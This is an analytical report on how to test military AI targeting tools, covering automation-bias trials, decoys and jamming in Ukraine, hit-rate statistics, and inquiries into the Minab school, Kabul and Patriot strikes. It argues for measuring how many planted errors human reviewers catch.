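Analysts using the software make the fewest errors overall, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would recommend buying it. But the software more than doubles their errors on deceptive cases. If the enemy made half of the 400 cases deceptive, analysts alone would make about 80 errors, and analysts using the software would make about 138.

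Testers should separate errors that the operator could catch from those she couldn't. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. Kahn and colleagues therefore used only the easier rounds to test for automation bias. In a military trial, some planted errors should come with a clue, such as children entering the supposed command post. Others should come with none, and the right response is then to ask for more information or hold fire. An operator who approves a strike without a clue either way has made a mistake, even if the building turns out to be military.

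Giving officers advice that is wrong at random is a mild test, because an enemy would choose the cases most likely to fool the officers as well as the AI. On a range, a red team can jam a drone's link just before a decoy appears, or have volunteers play farmers walking beside disguised fighters. The organisers can track everyone's real position, so they will know afterwards what each operator should have decided.

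Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people miss a larger share of things that are rare. In the mammogram trial, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, so the radiologists had far more chances to become suspicious than users of a more accurate system would. But rare errors make a trial long. If one mark in 50 is wrong, an operator has to review 1,500 marks to encounter 30 errors, which takes 25 hours at one minute per mark. Testers can spread the work over many operators and shifts. Showing the same 30 errors to 50 people gives a good estimate of how people differ, but it still tests only 30 errors.

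Testers should then repeat the trial at wartime pace, with five minutes per case, then one minute, then 20 seconds, and include operators at the end of a night shift. A commander could use the share of errors caught at each pace to judge how fast her staff can work before their review stops being useful.

A software update requires a new trial too, even if it makes the software more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the share of wrong marks from 10 to 5 percent, but operators who have come to rely on the software now catch 20 percent of the errors instead of 60. Uncaught errors would still make up 4 percent of all marks.

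### The dispute over human approval

US policy requires human oversight of the use of force, and officers cite that oversight when they defend AI targeting tools. Claude said a human would have to stay "in the loop for the foreseeable future" to check the software's plans and make the decision. Ohlund likewise says people make the final decisions.

Critics reply that an approval does not prove that anyone was in control. Witnesses made this argument to the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on September 16, 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials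 that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

The experiments mostly support the critics on the narrow point, since people who could reject wrong advice, including experienced radiologists, often accepted it. The results do not show that human approval is useless. A person may notice an absurd error that no test foresaw, and somebody has to be answerable for the strike. The cadets' results also give some reason to think that military training helps. Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues consider the best-known account of hasty approval, the seconds-long reviews reported for Lavender, likely incorrect. They attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

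The two sides disagree largely about how many errors officers catch, which an army can measure. Suppose a headquarters reviews 1,000 marks a day, of which 50 are wrong. If its officers catch 75 percent of the errors, about 12 get through; if they catch 10 percent, 45 do. In either case, the headquarters could truthfully report that a human approved every strike. The Pentagon's case would be much stronger if it published the share of planted errors its officers catch at the pace expected in war.

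## What use in Ukraine has shown

Russia and Ukraine have been trying to fool each other's sensors since the full-scale invasion of February 2022. The war therefore tests military AI against a real enemy's unscripted deception, but under conditions nobody controls. A unit that gets better drones may also have better pilots or easier targets, which makes the effect of the drones hard to isolate. Both armies keep most of their records secret, and most published figures come from soldiers, ministries and manufacturers, who have reasons to make their systems look good.

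### Decoys, covers and false signals

After the United States supplied Ukraine with HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, in 2022, Ukraine also put out fake launchers to draw Russian strikes. In *The Future of Deception in War*, a study for the think tank New America, Ryan and Singer (2025) describe the decoy artillery, radars and armoured vehicles that followed. These decoys have to fool both the cameras on drones and satellites and the people or software interpreting the pictures.

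By 2025, it was no longer enough for a decoy to look right. Crews also had to give it a source of heat for thermal cameras, send occasional transmissions from it for radio receivers, and leave vehicle tracks leading to it for anyone studying the ground from above. A test that shows a recogniser only photographs of inflatable tanks therefore tests it against an early kind of decoy.

Ryan and Singer describe these effects but do not measure them. The owner of the decoys could, because he knows which launchers are fake. If he has 10 real launchers and 30 fakes in similar places, and the enemy hits 4 real ones and 12 fakes, the enemy is hitting both kinds at the same rate and apparently cannot tell them apart. If the enemy hit 8 of each, it would be hitting real launchers at three times the rate of fakes. The owner could not tell from either count whether software or a person had made the mistakes.

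Russia also sends dozens of decoy drones on most nights to overload Ukraine's air defences and confuse the officers who direct them, and Ukraine uses decoys in its own long-range strikes. The decoys target radar, but they may also deceive acoustic sensors such as Ukraine's Zvook network, which uses microphones and AI to identify aircraft by their noise. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, only 1.6 percent of Zvook's results are false positives, but it is unclear what counts as a false positive. If a decoy has the same engine as an armed drone, the network can correctly report a drone and the defenders will still waste a missile on it.

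Russian crews have also laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. She gave no error rate to support the claim, but it is plausible given how much branches and netting lowered a detector's scores in the Dutch camouflage tests.

Jamming and false navigation signals target radio receivers. A jammer drowns out the link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signal that the drone navigates by. A false navigation signal makes the drone calculate the wrong position. To reach targets deep inside Russia, Ukrainian drones have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide, so some compare camera images with stored satellite images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* also describes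 drones that navigate by landmarks. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones, a problem that a trial with only enemy jammers would miss.

### What the software does under jamming

The pilot of a small attack drone steers using video that the drone sends back. Russian crews protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut this video link within about 200 to 300 metres, just when the pilot needs it most. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that takes over the steering for this last stretch.

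CSIS describes how two such products work. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching the signal quality. If he meets jamming, he can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once he sees and confirms a target, he locks the software onto it. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. The pilot can make small corrections unless the link fails, in which case the drone continues alone.

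The pilot decides what the object is, and the software only has to track it. If he locks onto an inflatable tank and the drone hits it, the guidance has worked even though the decoy fooled him. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalled a 20-kilometre strike that he said would have been impossible without the guidance. Reuters described the target only as "what appeared to be a Russian tank".

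The software can also lose its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such guidance for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025. He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but that small quadcopters had trouble getting within range and dealing with moving targets. Their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. The two figures may come from different cameras, and a tester would need to check this before using either.

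Russia also changed where it jammed. The head of another Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that jammers along the front line, away from the targets, made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. Software that locks onto a visible target doesn't help if the pilot can't get the drone close enough to see one. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a much simpler solution that leaves no radio link to jam.

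The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale, but that is now out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI guidance spread widely on Ukraine's short-range drones from 2025 and on its longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. That spring, the fixed-wing drones began sustained attacks on Russian supply convoys. Widespread use suggests that soldiers find the guidance worthwhile, but it is not evidence of how often the drones hit what their pilots intended.

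### What a hit rate counts

The best-known hit rates come from a Ukrainian official, whose 2024 remarks to Reuters appeared in The Christian Science Monitor, and from CSIS interviews with soldiers and manufacturers.

| Origin of the figures | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |
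| CSIS interviews, published in early 2025 | 10–20% overall, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |

CSIS's interviewees came from several organisations and agreed on the improvement. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each had counted separately, but they may have been repeating a number already in circulation, since the official had predicted about the same result months earlier. Neither account includes a count of launches and hits or rests on independent observation of the flights.

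The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. CSIS writes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is an increase of 3.5 to 8 times. Skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, and guidance roughly doubles that rate, so an army with good pilots should expect a smaller improvement than an army of beginners.

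A hit rate can also leave out most of the failures. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Jamming brings down 30 on the way, 20 never find a target, and another 10 find one but fail to lock on. Of the 40 that lock on, 30 hit. The unit can truthfully report a success rate of 75 percent per lock, 60 percent per target found or 30 percent per launch. A developer improving the tracking software needs the rate per lock, while a commander deciding how many drones to order needs the rate per launch.

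The most important failures are also the hardest to see. When a drone loses its link, it stops sending video, so the pilot cannot see the end of the flights for which he needs the software. Unless a second drone is filming, nobody may know whether the first one hit the tank, an empty field or a house. Units also have an incentive to publish mainly the videos that end in a hit.

Ukraine could have measured the benefit of guidance with little sacrifice while it was still scarce. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones produced in total. Most units were going to get none however the drones were distributed, so an experiment would not have required any pilot to give up a better drone. If the ministry had drawn lots among similar units and had them all record every launch before take-off, the difference in hits per launch would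 have been a fair estimate of the benefit.

### From the front to the developer

Ukraine's main system for analysing drone footage began with models that went out of date within months. In early 2022, volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team trained these models on video from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian columns were passing. When the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared from most of those roads and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at many sizes and angles.

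It then wrote labelling rules and built a large shared data set, along with a validation set that does not overlap with it. The validation set shows a particular tank in other colours and with camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets, which makes it a harder test than a random split. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height, and train a model on it inside the ministry's protected system.

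Ukraine has since expanded this exchange. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, describes the Dataroom, a secure system where Ukrainian companies train and validate their algorithms. More than 100 companies had access by mid-2026, according to *Development of interceptor drones*, a report based on a ministry statement. Many were using recordings from different sensors, times of day and kinds of weather to develop software that detects enemy drones automatically.

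Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov has called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in dealing with other countries, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner in the Avengers platform. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can now train models on 5 million frames, but the data cannot leave the platform.

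The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* quotes Fedorov as saying that Ukraine's annotated images come from tens of thousands of combat flights. That makes the collection more varied than continuous video, which would reach five million frames in only about 46 hours at 30 frames a second. The number of flights is therefore more useful to a tester than the number of frames.

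The ministry also says that its systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The ministry can calculate this percentage only from targets that somebody eventually found. If analysts know of 1,000 targets and the software helped to identify 700, the published share would be 70 percent. If another 500 targets stayed hidden from everyone, the true share would be 47 percent. Better Russian camouflage would hide more targets without changing the published figure. The figure also leaves out false positives.

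### How quickly a result ages

Ukrainian commanders told Ryan and Singer that drone operations change every two to three weeks and Russian ground tactics every two to three months. An officer who had led a tank brigade for four years said that deceptions from a year ago no longer work. Some defences can keep up with these changes. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to train a model, and then updates all the sensors remotely.

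This pace makes it hard to collect enough evidence before conditions change. Suppose a unit flies 20 guided missions in two weeks and 14 succeed. The observed success rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. After eight weeks and 80 missions at the same success rate, the range narrows to between 59 and 80 percent. By then the enemy may have changed methods three or four times, so the more precise figure is an average over several kinds of jamming, some of which are no longer used.

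Testers can partly solve this problem by pooling results from many units over the same two weeks. Four similar units would provide 80 missions without mixing old conditions with new ones. Testers should also report each two-week period separately, because a rate that falls from 85 to 55 percent has the same average as one that stays at 70 but calls for a very different decision. A report should name the jammers, decoys and software version involved, so that a reader a month later can judge which parts still apply.

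An enemy can also corrupt the results on purpose. Ryan and Singer cite earlier research for the RAND Corporation on introducing errors into an opponent's learning. For example, an army can leave an ineffective enemy decoy alone, or even pretend to fall for it, so that the enemy builds more of them. After a trial on a test range, the red team can tell developers whether a trick fooled it, but when a trick succeeds ten times in a row in combat, they have to consider whether the enemy wants them to keep using it.

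### Vehicles at the front and people in a town

Much of the experience in Ukraine concerns vehicles, guns and drones in areas that most civilians have left. Target-recognition software therefore looks more accurate there than it would in a town. If a system marked 90 percent of military vehicles as targets but also wrongly marked 20 percent of civilian ones, that poor result would be easy to overlook at the front because few civilian vehicles are there.

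| Place (invented) | Military vehicles in 1,000 | Correct marks | Civilian vehicles marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line road | 950 | 855 | 10 | 99% |
| Town behind the lines | 50 | 45 | 190 | 19% |

The problem is also hard to discover from the front-line record, because only 50 of every 1,000 vehicles in it are civilian. Their drivers may have been the few civilians with an urgent reason to be near the front.

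This problem is worse with civilian types of vehicle. The maker of ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, says its software can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. "Civilian car" here refers to the type of car, and soldiers also drive ordinary cars and vans. A picture in Axe's article shows a Ukrainian drone about to hit a Russian van. The pilot may have had good intelligence about who was inside, but could not have learned that from the label "van".

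This matters more as the drones' range grows. The fixed-wing drones that Axe describes operate up to about 150 miles from the front. Civilians live and drive in parts of occupied Ukraine within that distance, so a hit rate from a deserted road at the front is poor evidence about strikes there. Developers would need separate records for each distance band, including how many civilian vehicles pilots attacked and how many they saw and rejected.

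Ukraine's published statistics reveal even less about how well AI can recognise fighters without uniforms. A model that has learned to recognise the shape of a soldier in a trench may reliably detect people in a street, where most are civilians, without being able to tell which are fighters. The reported use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran involved targets in populated places, and the number of tanks destroyed in Ukraine does not show how well software can choose such targets.

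### The case for testing in a war

Peacetime requirements can leave out the enemy's most important weapon. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and soldiers found that Russian jamming made it lose contact. The original requirements would never have led a tester to look for this fault. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and helped to design a successor that can resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation.

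In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone on a range and then in combat. On the range, the drone flew against seven jammers operating at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front, and it flew another 95 kilometres into contested territory, found an air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the drones. Testing on the range first was sensible, since a failure there would have done much less harm. But this is the company's account of one mission, and even a drone that fails on 19 missions out of 20 could pass such a test.

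The main objection to testing prototypes in combat is that people who never agreed to take part bear the risk. Ukraine's government can invite a company to bring a prototype, and soldiers may welcome it, but nobody asks the families living near the target. A drone that swerves away from a vehicle at the last moment, as the Lancet did, would hit sand on a test range but could hit a home in a village. Nobody asks the people in the footage either, and although the frames stay on Ukraine's platform, a company may later sell a model trained on them for use in another war.

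Ukraine has a strong argument for using guided drones in its own defence. It has to fight with something, and a guided drone that usually hits the intended vehicle may endanger fewer bystanders than artillery or an unguided drone that drifts out of control. The argument is weaker when the main purpose is to help a foreign company demonstrate a product, because the company could do more of its testing elsewhere first.

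It also depends on someone recording the errors. A drone that loses contact because of jamming and hits a house may be recorded only as lost, or not recorded at all. Ukraine could require every company that tests at the front to report each launch, the last known position of each drone that lost contact, and any later report of damage nearby. Investigators could then compare those positions with the locations of civilian casualties, at least on the side of the front line they can reach.

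## Investigations of strikes that killed civilians

A strike that kills many civilians at once leaves wreckage, video and witnesses that investigators can use to trace the decisions behind it, whereas a drone that disappears over the front line often leaves nothing to investigate. The recent strike that matters most for tests of military AI took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

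Officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on an Iranian school and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The broadcaster NPR says in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that it has confirmed the finding that the US was responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon had not published its report by mid-October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

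### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers were also gone, and the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

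The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still listed the building as a military target. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the agency passed this label to US Central Command, which ran the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

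The software staff use to develop targets also contained warnings to re-check old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of the last days before the war. Diplomatic talks collapsed, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. Imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders were among those who reviewed the targets, and confidence in the school's military label stayed high throughout. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The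 Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

The age of the pictures doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence had been there for at least three years by then, so even the old pictures should have shown a building separated from the base. Perhaps nobody looked at them closely, or the people who did trusted the label more than the picture.

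These accounts from different outlets are also less independent than they appear. The DIA's reply to the Los Angeles Times report was addressed to Bloomberg, so the two outlets probably share their reporting on the 2019 note. CNN's sources separately described a surveillance tool whose findings never reached the database. Their account supports the story, although CNN may have talked to the same few officials as the other two outlets.

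A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report from September 2026. This fits the other accounts only partly, since they describe an old label on a building and do not mention a commander. Both could be true, because a tip about a commander would seem more credible if the file already described his location as a naval facility. But the two kinds of intelligence need different checks. Recent satellite images can show that a building has become a school, while a tip about one man's movements needs a second source within hours.

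### Counts of the dead

The published death tolls range from about 156 to 182.

| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 175 | "Most of them" |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted in July 2026 | 182 (children and teachers) | 168 |
| Independent investigators, as quoted in September 2026 | 157 | 123 |

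The first figure comes from The New York Times and the third from The New Arab. The other two appear in a newsletter, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai reports in *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* that the UN mission took its figure from the prosecutor. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, also gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Those numbers match the prosecutor's exactly, so they may not be a separate count.

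The lower figures are more credible because the prosecutor broke his total down by type of victim and the independent count was within one of his. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is still no final count.

### What AI did in the campaign

Several news organisations have reported that US forces used AI heavily in the first days of the war, but they describe its role differently. According to The Decoder, the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording. If software highlights a building and an officer later adds it to a list, one reporter might credit the software with the target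 and another the officer.

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, close to the number Claude is said to have suggested. Nobody has shown that these were the same targets or that Claude suggested the school. No public finding shows that AI chose the school or confirmed it as a military target.

Officials' accounts of AI's role have changed since the spring. In March, they told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to a common human mistake. By October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* was citing Bloomberg's finding that investigators considered over-reliance on AI a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

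The two statements are compatible if the software did not pick the school but staff wrongly relied on it to catch mistakes. Bloomberg found some evidence for this. According to The New Indian Express, some military personnel expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

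If both accounts are right, Maven could have passed verification, which checks software against its specification, and still failed validation, which checks it against its users' needs. A tester could have found this out with little effort by asking 20 officers what errors they expected the software to catch, planting 100 such errors in test files, and counting how many it flagged. If the officers expected it to flag old entries and it flagged none, they would need to know that before a war.

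Palantir has since developed features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might disqualify the target. The same test would show how well these features work. It should include correct files too, so that testers can count false alarms.

The Pentagon probably has records that could settle much of the argument. They might show whether the school was on a target list before Maven processed it, what the officers saw on their screens when they approved it, and whether anyone had loaded recent images of the site into the system.

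### Old data or haste

Those who blame the data can cite similar mistakes made without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. At Minab, more than six years passed between the analyst's note and the war, so a rush in the last few days cannot explain why nobody had corrected the entry. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA.

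The evidence of haste relates to the last chance to catch the error. If CNN's sources are right, staff saw a software warning that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway to save time. The reduced civilian-harm team could hardly have examined 1,000 targets either. The old entry is still just as important, because a quick review would have done no harm if the entry had been correct.

But the time may not have been too short. If comparing a target with recent images takes an hour, 100 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours each. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the military commands, according to The New York Times. They had other work, and some sites may have needed new images, but a few days might have been enough to check at least the entries that had triggered a warning. This evidence suggests that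 commanders prioritized speed over checking, and that AI made this easier because it could prepare targets faster than people could review them.

The degree of blame is a legal question. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the organisation's Washington director says the findings show a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake". The UN mission went further, finding that the US had acted recklessly, knowing of a substantial risk that it was striking a civilian object. The reported warnings would support that finding if the people who approved the strike saw them. AP reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

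### Tests that could have exposed the fault

A random check of the target database would probably have found outdated entries but might well have missed the school. If 1 percent of 1,000 entries were outdated, a random sample of 300 would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them, but only a 30 percent chance of including any particular building. Sampling is therefore a good way to decide whether the whole database needs checking, but it is a poor substitute for the full check.

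A sample limited to the oldest entries would need fewer cases. If one in ten of the oldest entries was wrong, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one error. Testers could then age a database in simulation to see how many wrong marks the old entries produce.

Neither check would show what officers do with a warning. To find out, testers could run a planning exercise that lists a real school in their own country as a barracks. They would record the building's true use in a separate tool, as the analyst did in 2019, and make recent images available to anyone who asks. The staff would have three days to approve 1,000 targets. If they approve the school, the testers can trace which warnings appeared and who dismissed them.

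The exercise should contain a realistic number of warnings. If 600 of the 1,000 entries trigger a warning and only six of those entries are wrong, officers will find no error in 99 of every 100 they check and may reasonably stop looking. It might be better to base warnings on the age of the entry combined with other evidence. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. An enemy could exploit this by labelling a headquarters as a school on a public map, so a mismatch should lead to further checks instead of automatically removing the target.

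### The Kabul drone strike

Analysts can misread even good live images. On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. There is no public evidence that AI selected him.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US intelligence expected another attack, possibly involving a white Corolla. Analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. The containers they thought held explosives probably held water.

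The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day, and acknowledged the mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 attributed the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though Said stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended having a red team in the strike cell to challenge its assumptions.

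The long observation may have made the analysts more confident than the evidence justified. If, for example, 90 percent of attackers and 30 percent of aid workers would load containers and stop at several addresses on a given day, seeing a driver do so would triple the odds that he was an attacker. If one white Corolla in 10,000 carried an attacker, the chance would rise only to about one in 3,300. The analysts had reason to start from higher odds because they also had other intelligence about places Ahmadi visited. But watching him visit more addresses added little evidence, because aid workers also make many stops throughout the day.

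To test for this error, an army could film 50 volunteers on ordinary days and film staged preparations for an attack on five other days. It would tell half of its analyst teams to expect an attack in a white car and give the other half no warning. If the warned teams mark 15 innocent drivers as attackers and the unwarned teams mark three, the warning has caused 12 extra errors. The army could then repeat the test with a red team that argues for the innocent explanation, and see how many of those errors remain.

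### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its software misidentified what it had detected. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Neither accident killed civilians, but the inquiries explain how an automated system can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

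The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not easily check with others. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused more on recognising general threats than on false alarms.

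The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic in a January 2005 summary of its study. This suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while the enemy launched nine ballistic missile attacks. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

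An ordinary test could hardly have measured an error that rare. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below two per million takes 1.5 million independent observations without an error. Staging the dangerous combination would be far more practical. Testers could fly friendly aircraft towards a battery with the aircraft's identification equipment switched off, cut the crew's communications, and keep the launchers from firing. Testers would learn more about this danger from twenty such flights than from thousands of normal ones.

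Testing alone would not have been enough. The board noted that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises. As with the analyst's note about Minab, this information existed before the deaths, but nobody did enough about it.

### Whether a perfect recogniser would have helped

The three cases show how differently the same test can perform.

| Test or remedy | Minab | Kabul | Patriot |
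|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded images or radar tracks | Would miss the fault | Would miss the fault | Would find it only if the recordings included friendly aircraft with failed identification |
| Ageing the target database | Would find it | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Red team that challenges each assessment | Probably, if it looked at recent images | Probably | Doubtful with one minute to decide |
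| Trial at wartime pace with planted errors | Would probably find it | Would probably find it | Would probably find it |
| Recogniser with no errors | Would help only if someone used it on the site and acted on the result | Might have helped by spotting the child | Would have prevented both shootings |

Perfect object recognition would have prevented the Patriot shootings, because the software had mistaken aircraft for missiles. In Kabul, it would have correctly identified a car, a man and some containers, but analysts would still have had to work out what the man was doing. It might also have reported a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch. That could have stopped the strike, but only if someone had seen the report in time and acted on it.

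To help at Minab, the recogniser would have had to process an image of the school, and its result would have had to reach the officers relying on the DIA's label. An analyst made essentially the right observation in 2019, but it had no effect, and a machine's accurate label could have ended up in the same unconnected tool. A more accurate weapon would not have helped either, since the UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

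A correctly identified target can still be wrong to hit with a particular weapon. The UN mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where it counted 22 civilian casualties. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission objected to a missile that scatters tungsten pellets over a wide area. Central Command denies striking the city. If the mission is right about the weapon, a test of target recognition would not have measured the danger to people nearby.

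### How a failure happened and how often

An inquiry can trace an error from one office to the next, which a test on 2,000 images cannot do. The reports on Minab suggest several faults that an army could look for elsewhere, such as unconnected databases and warnings that staff can dismiss. But because an inquiry starts from a disaster, it does not show how often such faults lead to one.

Suppose an army investigates five mistaken strikes and finds outdated intelligence behind all of them. If 90 percent of its targets rest on outdated intelligence, there is a 59 percent chance that all five strikes would too, even if the age of the intelligence made no difference. If only 10 percent of its targets rest on outdated intelligence, that chance is one in 100,000, and the army has found a serious cause. Investigators cannot distinguish these cases by studying only the mistaken strikes, so they also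 need to examine a random sample of strikes that went well.

If US forces used Maven for nearly all of the first day's targets, finding that they used it for the school would not be evidence that it made errors more likely. Investigators could compare targets that staff added in the last rushed days with targets they had prepared earlier, and both with targets from campaigns without AI. They would need to account for the kind of target, because a missile site in a desert is easier to verify than a building in a town.

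Records of near misses, such as schools and clinics that reviewers removed from the target list before the war, would also help. If reviewers removed 40, the review worked much better than the Minab strike alone suggests, and the 40 files would show which checks caught the errors. If they removed none from a list of 1,000, the list could have been very good, or nobody may have checked it for such sites. The number removed has not been published for the Iran campaign.

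### Reports that stay unpublished

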